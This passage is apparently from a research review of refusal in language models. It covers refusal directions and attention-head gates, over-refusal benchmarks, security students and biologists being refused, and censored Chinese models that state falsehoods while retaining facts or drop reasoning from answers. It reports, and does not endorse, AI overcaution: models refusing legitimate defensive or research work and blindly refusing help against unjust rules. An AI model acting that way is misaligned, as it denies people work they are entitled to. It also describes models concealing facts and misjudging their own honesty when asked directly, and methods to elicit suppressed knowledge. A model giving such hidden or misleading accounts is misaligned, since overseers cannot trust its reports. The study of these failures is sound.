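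A model may therefore refuse a request that it has correctly represented as harmless, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. More training on what counts as harmful would not necessarily prevent these false refusals. However, the groupings are averages over many prompts, so some false refusals may still begin with the model misjudging harm.

### More than one refusal direction

Later work has also challenged the idea of a single direction. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in several languages, describes work by Wollschläger and others that found families of directions, arranged in cones, any of which could control refusal.

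*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal. Some were refusals of unsafe requests, such as those for hate speech or help with crime. Others were false refusals, or refusals of requests that were incomplete, asked for something the model could not do, or treated the model as a person. In Gemma-2-9B, the directions for these kinds of refusal typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were almost at right angles. Safety refusals resembled each other more than they resembled refusals of incomplete or impossible requests.

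Those cosines are too low for the directions to be the same but far higher than unrelated directions would give. Part of the similarity may come from the method, because Joad and colleagues subtracted the same set of harmless prompts for most categories.

Surprisingly, adding any of the directions raised refusals of harmful and harmless prompts together, along nearly the same curve each time. The form of the refusal varied, and the model might cite a policy, ask for missing details or politely change the subject. To see why, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break an activation down into a small number of features. They found a core of features common to many kinds of refusal and a long tail of features specific to one kind.

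The refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found does control refusal, but steering along it raises the overall tendency to refuse and does little to make the model more selective about what it refuses.

### From detecting a topic to choosing a response

If a model can recognise a sensitive request without refusing it, something must connect recognition to response. Frank (2026, *How Alignment Routes*) looked for that connection using both harmful requests and questions about politically sensitive subjects in China.

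Frank first cites a companion study of four models that answered such political questions in Chinese. Qwen2.5-7B produced propaganda in 94% of its answers, while 88% of GLM-4-9B's answers were accurate. Yet in all four models, probes distinguished sensitive questions from ordinary ones with 94% to 99% accuracy, even on political categories left out of the probes' training. The models had learned to respond differently to topics they all detected.

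In Qwen3-8B, the signal that marks a question as sensitive forms at layers 15 and 16. It depends on the framing as well as the keyword, so the same word can score differently in two sentences. At layer 17, Frank identified one attention head, out of 1,152 in the model, as a likely "gate". This head concentrates on the sensitive word in sensitive prompts but attends to punctuation in matched ordinary prompts. Heads in later layers then amplify the signal towards refusal.

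The evidence for the gate comes from swapping the gate head's output between sensitive prompts and matched ordinary ones. The swap closed only about 1.1% of the measured gap between the two kinds of prompt, but this was still far more than chance would produce. Disabling the head also weakened five of the six later heads that Frank tested. Frank found the same order of events at different layers in Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B, though the links between the gate and the later heads were weaker.

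The gate is a trigger within a larger system and does not determine the response alone. Phi-4-mini refused all 33 harmful prompts before Frank disabled the corresponding head, and 32 of them afterwards. Only interventions spread over several layers changed its behaviour much. MLP blocks also carry part of the signal, but Frank has not yet worked out how. A quicker screen found candidate gates in nine more models, but this is too little evidence to show that those models work the same way.

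This fits the proposal by Guo and colleagues that safety training connects refusal to the model's existing ability to recognize harm, and it adds some detail about which parts of the network make the connection.

### Refusing from ignorance and refusing for safety

Models also learn to decline questions that they cannot answer. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, asked whether this uses the same mechanism as refusing for safety. They wrote 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. For example, one prompt in a set might be about finding the phone number of a fictional person, whom the model cannot know about, and another about finding a real person's private number. The other two prompts would be similar versions of these that the model should answer.

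Across six models, the directions for safety refusals and knowledge refusals had cosine similarities of about 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar. A probe trained on safety refusals identified knowledge refusals with 81% to 86% accuracy, but a probe trained on knowledge refusals was only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%.

The reasons for refusing separated clearly only in the final layers. There, the common part of the two directions was associated with words such as "sorry", while the difference between them separated words about availability from words about law and privacy. Son and colleagues conclude that refusal forms first in a model and the specific reason for it forms later. This would also explain how a model steered into refusing could produce a safety warning about yoga.

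If the two kinds of refusal overlap, training a model on one may affect the other. Son and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning three instruction-tuned models for both, in either order. They then measured how often the models answered correctly or refused on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and how often they refused the harmless prompts in XSTest.

| Model and training | TriviaQA correct | TriviaQA refused | Harmless prompts refused |
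|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 63.1% | 17.2% | 26.4% |
| Knowledge first, then safety | 57.5% | 30.5% | 15.2% |
| Safety first, then knowledge | 42.2% | 49.5% | 74.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 45.3% | 24.5% | 35.3% |
| Knowledge first, then safety | 44.8% | 43.6% | 18.2% |
| Safety first, then knowledge | 41.1% | 43.6% | 65.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B, original | 68.2% | 12.2% | 82.8% |
| Knowledge first, then safety | 67.5% | 23.7% | 32.4% |
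| Safety first, then knowledge | 43.6% | 44.9% | 84.2% |

Training for safety first lowered the share of correct answers by more than 20 percentage points in Llama and Gemma, but by only about 4 in Qwen. Llama's wrong answers also fell, from 19.8% to 8.3%, so it was refusing questions it had once answered correctly rather than getting more of them wrong. That looks like suppression, but a model trained to decline when it does not know the answer would also decline if it had lost the fact.

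Son and colleagues think that safety training suppresses answers broadly when knowledge training follows it. The last stage may also have its own effect. Llama refused 59.6% of the harmless prompts after knowledge training alone, but only 12.4% after safety training alone, because the safety data included harmless requests that the model should answer. Ending with safety training could have undone many of the unnecessary refusals that knowledge training had introduced.

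### How far into an answer safety training reaches

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found that the effects of safety training are concentrated in the first few tokens of an answer. Researchers can see this by comparing how probable each token of an unsafe answer is under the base model and the aligned one. After the first few tokens, the two models assign more similar probabilities.

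This interpretation, often called shallow alignment, holds that safety training teaches a model how to begin a refusal but little about stopping partway through a harmful answer. However, the finding is based on Gemma and Llama-2, models from 2024 or earlier, and newer results suggest that how deep the alignment goes depends on how developers train the model.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard DPO with a version that introduces the training in stages. It measures how strongly each method suppresses successive tokens of an unsafe answer, averaged over 200 answers. Between tokens 20 and 100, the average across three models was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the staged version. Standard DPO therefore had some effect well beyond the opening of the answer, but a much smaller one than staged training.

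A model can also recognise harm deep into an answer, even when its behaviour shows little sign of it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that as an answer gets longer, the model's activations make it easier to tell whether the answer is harmful. The signal is weak at the answer's own tokens and much clearer if researchers insert the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn. Zhao and colleagues found the signal for refusal at the same kind of tokens. The model may continue to recognise harm throughout the answer, while the link between recognition and response is shallow.

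The number of tokens affected is also only one measure of how deep safety training goes. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* acknowledges that safety may have several dimensions, and a change that shows up mainly in an answer's first words can still involve many layers, as it did in Phi-4-mini. Post-training can change internal representations too. In Llama-3.1-8B, the refusal direction changed almost completely. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, treats the claim that safety training changes a model's output without fully changing its representations as a hypothesis about particular models and interventions. Testing it requires access to the weights, which outside researchers do not have for closed commercial models.

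## Refusing harmless requests

Steering a model along its refusal direction makes it refuse harmful and harmless requests alike, so it needs a reliable way to distinguish them, which it learns from its safety examples. If few of those examples are harmless requests with alarming words in them, the model learns too broad a rule and refuses harmless requests that contain such words.

### How the rule spreads

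Suppose a developer fine-tunes a base model on 20,000 ordinary questions with answers and 1,000 harmful requests with refusals. The word "kill" appears in 60 of the harmful requests and in three of the ordinary questions. These word counts are invented, but they show how the rule forms:

1. Of the 63 training prompts that contain "kill", 60 call for a refusal. A model that refused every prompt with the word in it would be right on 95% of them.
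2. Each of the 60 refusals shifts the weights, which makes refusal more likely for that prompt and for prompts that resemble it. Prompts that share a striking word tend to resemble each other.
3. Only three prompts push the other way. A model that got all three wrong would lose very little over 21,000 examples, so training does little to teach it the difference between killing a person and killing a process.
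4. When a programmer later asks how to kill a Python process, the question looks more like the 60 prompts than the three, and the model refuses.

Röttger and colleagues call this lexical overfitting and consider it the likely cause of the false refusals they found in 2023. The Llama 2 model they tested was ten times the size of their Mistral model and generally more capable, yet it refused far more harmless questions. The fine-tuning data is therefore a better explanation than weak language skills. Meta had not published that data, so the researchers could not count how often words like "kill" appeared in harmless contexts.

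Refusal can also spread to prompts that contain no dangerous-sounding words. In the early and middle stages of fine-tuning, the smallest model that Lu and colleagues trained assigned a probability of about 10% to refusing ordinary prompts, such as a request to describe how a hurricane forms. The model apparently became more likely to refuse in general before it learned when to refuse.

### How few examples are enough

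Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, tested the effect of adding more refusals to a model's fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's first LLaMA model on 20,000 general instructions plus 100 to 2,000 safety examples, each pairing a harmful request with a safe reply. The requests came from a dataset in which hired workers had tried to provoke a chatbot into harmful answers. GPT-3.5 wrote the replies, most of which were refusals.

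Trained without safety examples, the model gave unsafe answers to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. As few as 100 safety examples made its answers less harmful, and 500 to 1,000 (about 2% to 5% of the training mixture) made them substantially less harmful. General ability hardly changed. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, the model scored 77.16% with no safety examples and 77.09% with 2,000.

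Bianchi and colleagues tested 50 harmless prompts that looked harmful, taken from an early version of XSTest. The model trained on 2,000 safety examples gave overcautious replies to more than half of them. A developer who checked only the standard benchmarks would have missed this. The researchers suspect that the training data contained too few prompts like these, which is the shortage described in step 3 above.

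They also found that the models' refusals depended on the form of the training prompts. Models trained to refuse harmful questions complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained to refuse harmful instructions. A model trained on a narrow set of examples can therefore refuse harmless prompts that share the training prompts' vocabulary while complying with harmful ones that are phrased differently.

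These models are outdated, but Lu and colleagues found the same pattern in models from 2024. Developers now often add training examples in which harmless requests that resemble harmful ones get proper answers, as the Olmo 3 team did.

### Tests for false refusal

Röttger and colleagues wrote XSTest's 250 harmless questions by hand, 25 for each of ten types. Some use a word with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), a figure of speech, or a violent verb with a harmless object, such as weeds. Others are set in a video game, ask for a definition, or concern a historical event. The researchers also made small edits to these questions to produce 200 harmful ones, which help identify models that answer everything.

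The researchers read every reply and marked it as full compliance, partial refusal or full refusal. In a partial refusal, the model might warn that killing time at an airport is unsafe and then suggest ways to pass the time. Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the harmless questions and partly refused another 21.6%. When the researchers removed its system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before a conversation) without changing its weights, full refusals fell to 14% and partial refusals to 15.6%. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4%, mostly questions about the private details of fictional characters.

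By 2024, XSTest had become too easy for the best models. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) used language models to build a larger test, *OR-Bench*. Mixtral, a model with few safety restrictions, wrote harmful prompts in ten categories and turned each one into five prompts that sounded harmful but were not. Three other models voted on whether the rewritten prompts were safe, and 80,000 harmless ones remained after this filtering. For a harder subset of about 1,000, the researchers kept only prompts that at least three large or recent models had refused. The test also includes 600 harmful prompts.

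A program searched replies to the full set for stock refusal phrases, and GPT-4 judged replies to the smaller sets. Refusal rates on the hard subset are high because of how the researchers chose its prompts. Claude 3 Opus refused 91% of them, but Cui and colleagues consider the full set a better guide to normal use. They also estimate that about 1.8% of the prompts that passed the vote were harmful. The share is probably higher in the hard subset, since models are more likely to refuse harmful prompts, so some refusals counted as mistakes there may be correct.

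Across 32 models from 2023 and 2024, those that refused a larger share of harmful prompts also tended to refuse a larger share of harmless ones. The rank correlation was 0.89, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. Successive versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo show the same trade-off. From March 2023 to January 2024, the refusal rate on the hard subset of harmless prompts fell from 57.4% to 12.7%, but the January 2024 version refused only 62% of harmful prompts.

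The correlation describes what developers had achieved by then and doesn't limit what they can achieve. GPT-4 models refused far more harmful prompts than the last GPT-3.5 Turbo did, with similarly few false refusals. Extra caution also increased false refusals more in some models than in others. When Cui and colleagues added a system prompt asking for safe and helpful answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo refused about 35% more harmful prompts and 55% more harmless ones. Mistral Large refused about 20% more harmful prompts and only 10% more harmless ones.

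XSTest and OR-Bench mainly measure whether a model refused. But many sensitive questions have a good answer that leaves out the dangerous part, so *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) scores such replies separately as "safe partial compliance". One model wrote harmless prompts that sounded harmful, and another criticised them. A prompt was kept only if at least one model in a pool refused it. Human annotators then selected the 1,100 test prompts, which cover 44 categories.

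The newest of the 29 models tested dated from early 2025. GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fully complied with fewer than half of the prompts. DeepSeek-R1 fully complied with 87.5% and gave at least a partial answer to 99.7%. Size made no consistent difference. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters fully complied with 78% of the prompts, and one with 405 billion fully complied with 56%. As with Llama 2 and Mistral, the training data seem to matter more than general ability. These scores cover only harmless prompts, so a model that answered everything, including harmful requests, would get full marks.

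*Please refuse to answer me!* (Qi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent scores for three small open models, two from 2024 and one, Qwen3-8B, from 2025. The last column is an average over three sets of harmful prompts.

| Model | Harmless XSTest prompts refused | Harmless OR-Bench prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 5.2% | 67.2% | 99.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.6% | 78.7% | 99.7% |
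| Qwen3-8B | 4.0% | 30.6% | 99.4% |

Qwen3-8B refused less than half as many harmless OR-Bench prompts as the two older models, but about as many harmful ones. The older models' OR-Bench figures are close to those Cui and colleagues reported for the hard subset, so Qi and colleagues probably used that subset.

Scores from different papers are risky to compare. Son and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on XSTest's harmless prompts and found refusal rates about five times those in this table. The two teams probably prompted the models or scored their replies differently, and such differences can affect the scores more than the choice of model does.

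### Defenders who sound like attackers

Researchers write benchmark prompts to provoke refusals, so the scores do not show how often models refuse people at work. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but the three models refused 12.2% overall: Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama-3.3-70B 6.6%. All three date from 2024, so these rates do not describe current products.

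The researchers' 12.2% figure includes flat refusals, deflections such as advice to consult a professional, and vague answers without usable detail, though Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, calls them all outright refusals.

The models refused most often in some of the most important work. They refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (closing off a system's weak points), 34.3% about malware analysis and 22.7% about assessing vulnerabilities. They refused no requests about reading logs, which rarely involve words associated with attacks.

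Prompts with attack vocabulary, such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", were refused 30.5% of the time, 2.72 times the 11.2% rate for other prompts. The students wrote these prompts for different tasks, which may explain part of the gap. The published rates imply that about 120 prompts contained these words and accounted for fewer than 40 of the 291 refusals.

Campbell and colleagues then trained classifiers to predict which prompts the models had refused. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random refused prompt above a random answered one, so guessing scores 0.5. A classifier given only whether a prompt contained attack words or a claim of authorisation scored 0.572. One given an embedding, a list of numbers representing the content of the whole prompt, scored 0.827.

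The models therefore seem to have learned something broader than a list of forbidden words. Alarming words make a prompt more similar to the requests a model refuses, but a prompt can resemble those requests without containing such words. However, embeddings also reflect many words that were not on the researchers' list, so the result does not rule out that the models are responding to a wider set of words.

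Stating that they had permission did not help the students. Prompts that mentioned authorisation, for example by saying the user was on the defending team, were refused 21.8% of the time, compared with 11.6% for the rest. When the researchers reworded those prompts to remove the claim, the refusal rate on the same tasks fell to 13.7%, which suggests the claim itself caused some refusals. Prompts with both attack vocabulary and a claim of authorisation had the highest refusal rate, 50%, but the published figures imply there were only about ten of them.

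One possible explanation is that the models have learned to associate claims of authorisation with attackers, who often make them. A chatbot cannot check who is typing, so giving such claims little weight would be reasonable, but the students were more likely to get help if they left out a true and relevant fact. Campbell and colleagues expect this to matter more for automated agents, which they did not test, because agents' instructions often describe their defensive role and agents may be unable to rephrase a refused request.

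### Biology research

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on commercial models from 2026 (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) and several earlier versions. Pairing these models with different harnesses, the software that lets a model read files and use tools, gave 16 configurations. Each configuration attempted 107 tasks three times.

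Fourteen specialists wrote the tasks. They adapted 61 "Routine" tasks from published research. Many of these tasks contain alarming terms. One asks for molecules that bind to a cobra toxin, which a researcher might need for an antivenom. The other 46 "Red-Team" tasks sound ordinary but contain a hidden hazard, usually in an attached data file. One asks for help producing a protein that can be identified as toxic only from the file.

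Refusal rates across configurations ranged from 7% to 74% on Routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on Red-Team tasks. Nearly every configuration refused Routine tasks more often than Red-Team tasks. Configurations that refused more Routine tasks also tended to refuse more Red-Team tasks (correlation 0.91). Wintermute and colleagues conclude that refusals depended more on the wording of the request than on the biology behind it.

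The design partly explains why the models did worse on the harmless tasks. The Routine tasks often contain alarming words, while the specialists wrote the Red-Team tasks to avoid them. The results therefore show that wording can mislead these systems, but not that they refuse harmless biology more often than dangerous biology in everyday use. The researchers do not claim that the Routine tasks are perfectly safe. Some are dual-use, and a company may want its model to refuse them, in which case refusing them would not be a mistake.

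Most of these refusals came from safety classifiers that blocked the request before the model could process it, rather than from the model's own training. GPT-5.5's classifier blocked 40% of Routine tasks, while the model refused only 4%.

Wintermute and colleagues also asked the models to judge whether each task was safe instead of carrying it out. GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused 14.5% to 19.6% of Red-Team tasks this way, up from 13%. The researchers see this as a sign that reasoning can uncover hidden dangers. But in one configuration of the judging test, GPT-5.5 itself refused 20% of Routine tasks, so looking for danger seems to have increased both correct and mistaken refusals. The classifiers blocked so many requests that few runs remained for this comparison.

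LatchBio, a company whose staff helped create the benchmark, later tested Grok 4.6 and gave it the best score so far. The score combines refusals of Red-Team tasks with completed Routine tasks, so readers can't tell from it how much each contributed.

Models can do much better when the danger is obvious. *BioTIER* (2026) reports how often 52 models refused high-risk biology prompts as intended. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 96.4% of the time and DeepSeek-V3.1 only 5.6%. Claude Haiku 4.5, from the same company as Sonnet, did so 41.1% of the time. The difficulty of the prompts alone can't explain such large gaps, which suggest that developers differ widely in how much they try to block.

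### Rare harm and frequent mistakes

A model that rarely refuses harmless requests can still be wrong most of the time when it refuses. Suppose a model receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and it refuses 95% of the harmful ones and 1% of the harmless ones. It will refuse 95 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones, so about 99% of its refusals will be mistakes.

The table shows what happens if the false refusal rate falls and the model continues to catch 95 of the 100 harmful requests.

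| False refusal rate | Harmless requests refused | Share of refusals that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 91% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 51% |

These numbers are illustrative. The benchmark scores above cannot replace the 1%, because the benchmark prompts were chosen to be difficult, and Cui and colleagues note that ordinary prompts produce very few refusals. The proportion of harmful requests also varies by subject. If one request in 100 were harmful, as might be true of a narrow, dangerous topic, about half of the same model's refusals would be wrong.

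False refusals also affect some users more than others. Someone who asks for recipes may never see one, while a security analyst or a virologist may see them every day. The average false refusal rate can therefore look negligible even when the model is close to useless for a particular profession.

### Where to set the threshold

A high share of mistaken refusals does not prove that a model refuses too much, because refusing a harmless request can do far less harm than answering a dangerous one. A false refusal may waste a minute of a programmer's time, while a single answer that helps someone start an epidemic could kill many people. In discussing their own test, Röttger and colleagues likewise do not treat false refusals and unsafe answers as equally serious, and they think some false refusals are worth tolerating if they make a model significantly safer.

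A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, H the expected harm from answering a harmful request, and C the cost of refusing a harmless one. Refusing is the better choice when:

**p × H > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C / (C + H)**

If H is 100 times C, the model should refuse once the probability of harm exceeds about 1%. If H is a million times C, the threshold falls to about one in a million. The argument from catastrophe is therefore sound within limits, and for the worst harms it justifies refusing many people who have good reasons to ask.

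It does not justify every additional refusal, however. In the example above, the model refuses about 105 harmless requests for each harmful one it stops. If a stricter version stopped 99 harmful requests instead of 95 but refused 5% of harmless ones, it would refuse 39,996 more harmless requests, or 9,999 for each additional harmful one stopped. That trade-off may be good if the harm is an epidemic and very bad if it is a rude joke, so a single threshold for all subjects makes little sense.

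H should include only the harm the answer adds. H is smaller if the information is easy to find elsewhere, if the person is unlikely to succeed even with help, or if other safeguards would stop them. Wintermute and colleagues list some of these safeguards for biology, including DNA order screening and institutional safety oversight. Campbell and colleagues argue that attackers can use models without safety training, which would also make H smaller, although their study did not examine attackers.

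C can also be large. A student whose server is under attack loses more than a programmer who can rephrase a question, and a refusal that delays the repair of a hospital's network could do serious harm. Who is asking also matters. Wintermute and colleagues argue that a public chatbot and a platform restricted to verified scientists should not have to meet the same standard. Verification lowers p for everyone on the platform, but an unsupported claim in a prompt lowers it much less because anyone can type one.

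Changing the threshold reduces one error but increases the other, while a model that distinguishes requests better can reduce both. Refusal rates alone do not measure this ability, so *RefusalBench* (2026) uses Youden's J, the share of risky requests that a model refuses minus the share of harmless requests that it refuses. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores zero. If the Routine tasks in BioSecBench-Refusal count as harmless, nearly every configuration would score below zero on that test.

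Developers may be able to reduce refusals of harmless requests without giving up much safety. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that overcautious models mostly refused questions close to dangerous areas of knowledge, rather than refusing harmless biology indiscriminately. SecureBio concludes that the trade-off is "real but bounded" and that a clearer line between dangerous and harmless knowledge would probably reduce these mistakes.

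## Facts and associations that remain beneath the trained answer

A refusal at least shows the user that something is missing. Training can also make a model state a falsehood in place of a fact it has learned, decline to help after discussing why help might be justified, or reject a stereotype in words but follow it in its choices. The user may notice nothing unusual in these cases, so researchers need other evidence of what the training has hidden.

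### False answers on censored subjects

Chinese developers train their models to avoid or distort subjects that are politically sensitive in China. Many of these models are open, so outsiders can question them repeatedly and examine their activations. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. When they asked how policies in Xinjiang had affected Uyghur traditions, Qwen3 usually replied that the government had always protected them. It occasionally answered truthfully, which suggested that it had learned the facts and that later training had made it less likely to state them.

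The researchers had GPT-5.2 write 960 questions on 12 subjects, including Tibet, the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. Qwen3-32B answered each question five times. The researchers kept the 100 questions with the least accurate answers, using ten to adjust their methods and the other 90 for the test.

To build a list of correct facts, they collected 20 answers to each question from GPT-4.1-mini, an American model that discusses these subjects freely. They broke the answers into single facts and kept those that appeared at least three times and passed a check by a second model. This left more than 1,500 facts. A grading model then compared each test answer with the list and scored its honesty from 0 to 100 based on accuracy and completeness.

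Casademunt and colleagues then tried to get more truthful answers by changing the prompt, the setting of the question or the model itself. The table shows the method that produced the highest honesty score for each model. A false claim is a statement that contradicts a fact on the list.

| Model | Honesty score | Score with best method | Answers with a false claim | With best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
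| Qwen3-32B | 42.8 | 66.1 | 36.6% | 20.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 17.2 | 40.2 | 45.4% | 37.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 15.3 | 82.6 | 37.6% | 5.6% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 27.1 | 75.6 | 43.8% | 13.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini (for comparison) | 94.0 | – | 3.9% | – |

No method removed every false answer. The two largest censored models improved the most, so the censorship was not harder to bypass in more capable models.

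The best evidence that the models had kept the facts comes from Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. Across ten answers per question, it stated 26% of the listed facts correctly more often than it contradicted them. That share rose to 73% after the model was trained on examples of honesty unrelated to the censored subjects. The examples could not have taught it the missing facts. Earlier causal tracing had shown that post-training leaves ordinary facts about cities and countries in place, and this result extends the finding to facts that developers wanted the model to withhold.

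The scores do not show how often these models give false answers in normal use, because the researchers chose questions that Qwen3-32B answered badly. They scored a false answer 0, a refusal 50 and a correct answer 100, then kept the questions with the lowest averages, which favoured questions that drew false answers over those that drew refusals. Qwen3-32B's refusal rate of only 6.4% on the resulting test therefore partly reflects how the questions were chosen.

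The study also did not test the base models, so some of the false answers may come from pretraining. Chinese web text contains many official descriptions of these subjects. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026) found that several Western models gave answers closer to Beijing's position on Taiwan when asked in Chinese than in English, and suggested Chinese-language training data as a cause. However, some of the methods that Casademunt and colleagues tried seemed to work by disrupting a habit of concealment rather than by encouraging honesty, which is easier to explain if post-training created the habit.

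### Models that can mark their own answers

Casademunt and colleagues also asked the censored models to judge whether their own answers were accurate, presenting each answer as another model's. Qwen3-32B flagged 80.9% of its untruthful answers and wrongly flagged 8.3% of its truthful ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on the two kinds of answer, was 86.3%. GPT-4.1-mini, which doesn't have the censorship, did only a little better on the same answers, at 91.8%.

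The smaller model's accuracy depended heavily on how the researchers asked. When it judged answers presented as another model's work, its balanced accuracy was 83.2%. When the researchers asked directly whether its last answer contained inaccurate or biased statements, this fell to 34.4%, worse than guessing. It reported a problem in 20.5% of its untruthful answers and 51.6% of its truthful ones. A direct question about honesty can therefore mislead an investigator even when the model can tell true answers from false ones.

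The researchers found similar evidence inside the network using probes. They trained the probes on simple statements that followed an instruction to be accurate or inaccurate, with no examples from the censored subjects. The probes still separated truthful answers about those subjects from untruthful ones, with a balanced accuracy of 71.3% in the larger model and 82.7% in the smaller one.

These figures cover only clear cases, because the researchers left out answers for which their measures of honesty gave conflicting results. An answer that mixes accurate facts with a misleading omission would be harder to classify.

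If a model can identify its own answer as false, fine-tuning has replaced the answer without erasing the fact learned in pretraining, because the model would otherwise have nothing to check the answer against.

### Reasoning that the final answer leaves out

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, so auditors can compare the reasoning with the answer. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) did this for DeepSeek-R1 in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, using tests from February and March 2025. They took 646 topics from the archive of China Digital Times, a news organisation that preserves material censored in China, and asked the model in Chinese to comment on each as a social issue in China. For comparison, they used 20 topics unrelated to China, such as the 2021 Suez Canal blockage.

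Only 12 of the 646 topics produced an error message or a blank reply. For another 72, about 11%, the reasoning contained words from the topic but the final answer contained none of them. The comparison topics produced neither result. Topics about legal institutions, politics and history showed these problems most often, while those about technology and the environment showed none by this measure.

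Qiu and colleagues then gave R1's reasoning to a related model, DeepSeek-V3, and treated its replies as estimates of what R1's final answers should have contained. On topics about particular events, R1's answers used words such as "oversight", "participation" and "media" less often than DeepSeek-V3's. On broader topics, R1's answers used "innovation" and "enhance" more often. The researchers note that both words are common in *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper.

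Word counts are a crude measure of censorship, since an answer can discuss a topic without repeating its name and can mention innovation without being propaganda. DeepSeek-V3 may also share some of R1's constraints, in which case the comparison would miss anything both models omit. Qiu and colleagues used DeepSeek's online service, where four requests returned an error before R1 had written any reasoning, so at least some of the blocking happened outside the model. DeepSeek has not disclosed whether any filter operates between the reasoning and the answer, so the researchers cannot separate the effect of training from that of other software.

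Reasoning also does not reliably lead a model to state suppressed facts. Casademunt and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B's honesty score was 42.1 with reasoning on and 42.8 with it off.

### Discussing an unjust rule and refusing anyway

Web forums contain a lot of advice on getting around the rules of employers, landlords and homeowners' associations. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested whether models distinguish fair rules from unfair ones when someone asks for help breaking one.

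They had Gemini 3 Pro Preview write 1,290 requests involving 19 kinds of authority, from national governments to sports clubs and creditors. In the control cases, the rule was fair and properly applied. In the others, it had one of four defects:

- The body that imposed it had no authority to do so.
- The rule itself was unjust, arbitrary or obsolete.
- Somebody had applied a reasonable rule unfairly, for example retroactively.
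- The rule was valid, but the user had a compelling reason to break it.

Automated checks removed cases where a moderate observer might defend the rule, or where the user's plan gave a model another reason to refuse, such as forgery. MINT Research's *Evaluations of Model Judgment and Safety* describes one of the remaining cases. A school employee wanted to change a transgender student's name back in an attendance log, because an automatic email would otherwise reach the student's violent parent that night. Gemini 3.1 Pro declined and offered to explain how database triggers work.

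Pattison and colleagues collected answers from 18 model configurations, including versions of Claude 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The models refused or deflected 75.4% of the 19,430 requests that involved a defective rule. They helped with the other 24.6%, compared with 4.2% of requests to break a fair rule, so whether the rule was defective had some effect. Many of the requests also called for knowledge that could be dangerous in itself, but the models still refused 59.6% of the requests that didn't call for such knowledge.

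The models helped to break defective rules at very different rates, from 7.7% for a version of GPT-5.4 mini to 58.0% for Grok 4. But Grok 4 also helped to break fair rules 33.5% of the time, so much of its higher score came from refusing less in general.

The models discussed whether the rule deserved to be followed in 57.5% of their responses about defective rules, and in more than half of their refusals. Pattison and colleagues conclude that the models can reason about a rule's legitimacy but that this reasoning does not control whether they refuse. Zhao and colleagues' finding that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately makes this plausible, although neither study tested the connection.

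The 57.5% figure counts every response that treated the rule's legitimacy as an open question, including those that went on to defend the rule. GPT-5.4 graded the responses. Two human reviewers checked 200 of its verdicts and found that it reported such discussion too readily, so the true share is probably lower and may be less than half. Their agreement with GPT-5.4, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.59 and 0.51.

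The grader was much more reliable on other points. It agreed closely with the reviewers on whether a model had helped, deflected or refused (kappas of 0.89 and 0.93), so the 75.4% figure is sounder. When it classified a response as not discussing the rule's legitimacy, the reviewers' consensus supported it 96% of the time. If that rate held for the whole dataset, at least 41% of the responses did not discuss legitimacy at all, which is a more literal case of blind refusal than the one the researchers emphasise.

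Some of these refusals may not have been mistakes. The 75.4% includes replies that offered sympathy, general information or a legal route but did not help the user break the rule. A developer could reasonably prefer such replies, because a chatbot gets only the user's side of the story and cannot check it. The grader recorded some independent harm in about 70% of the responses that did not help, though the reviewers thought it also did this too often. Responses that neither discussed the rule nor cited another harm made up 2.3% of Claude Opus 4.6's answers about defective rules and 27.8% of those from the GPT-5.4 mini version. This gap suggests that developers can substantially reduce the least thoughtful refusals.

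### Stereotypes that direct questions miss

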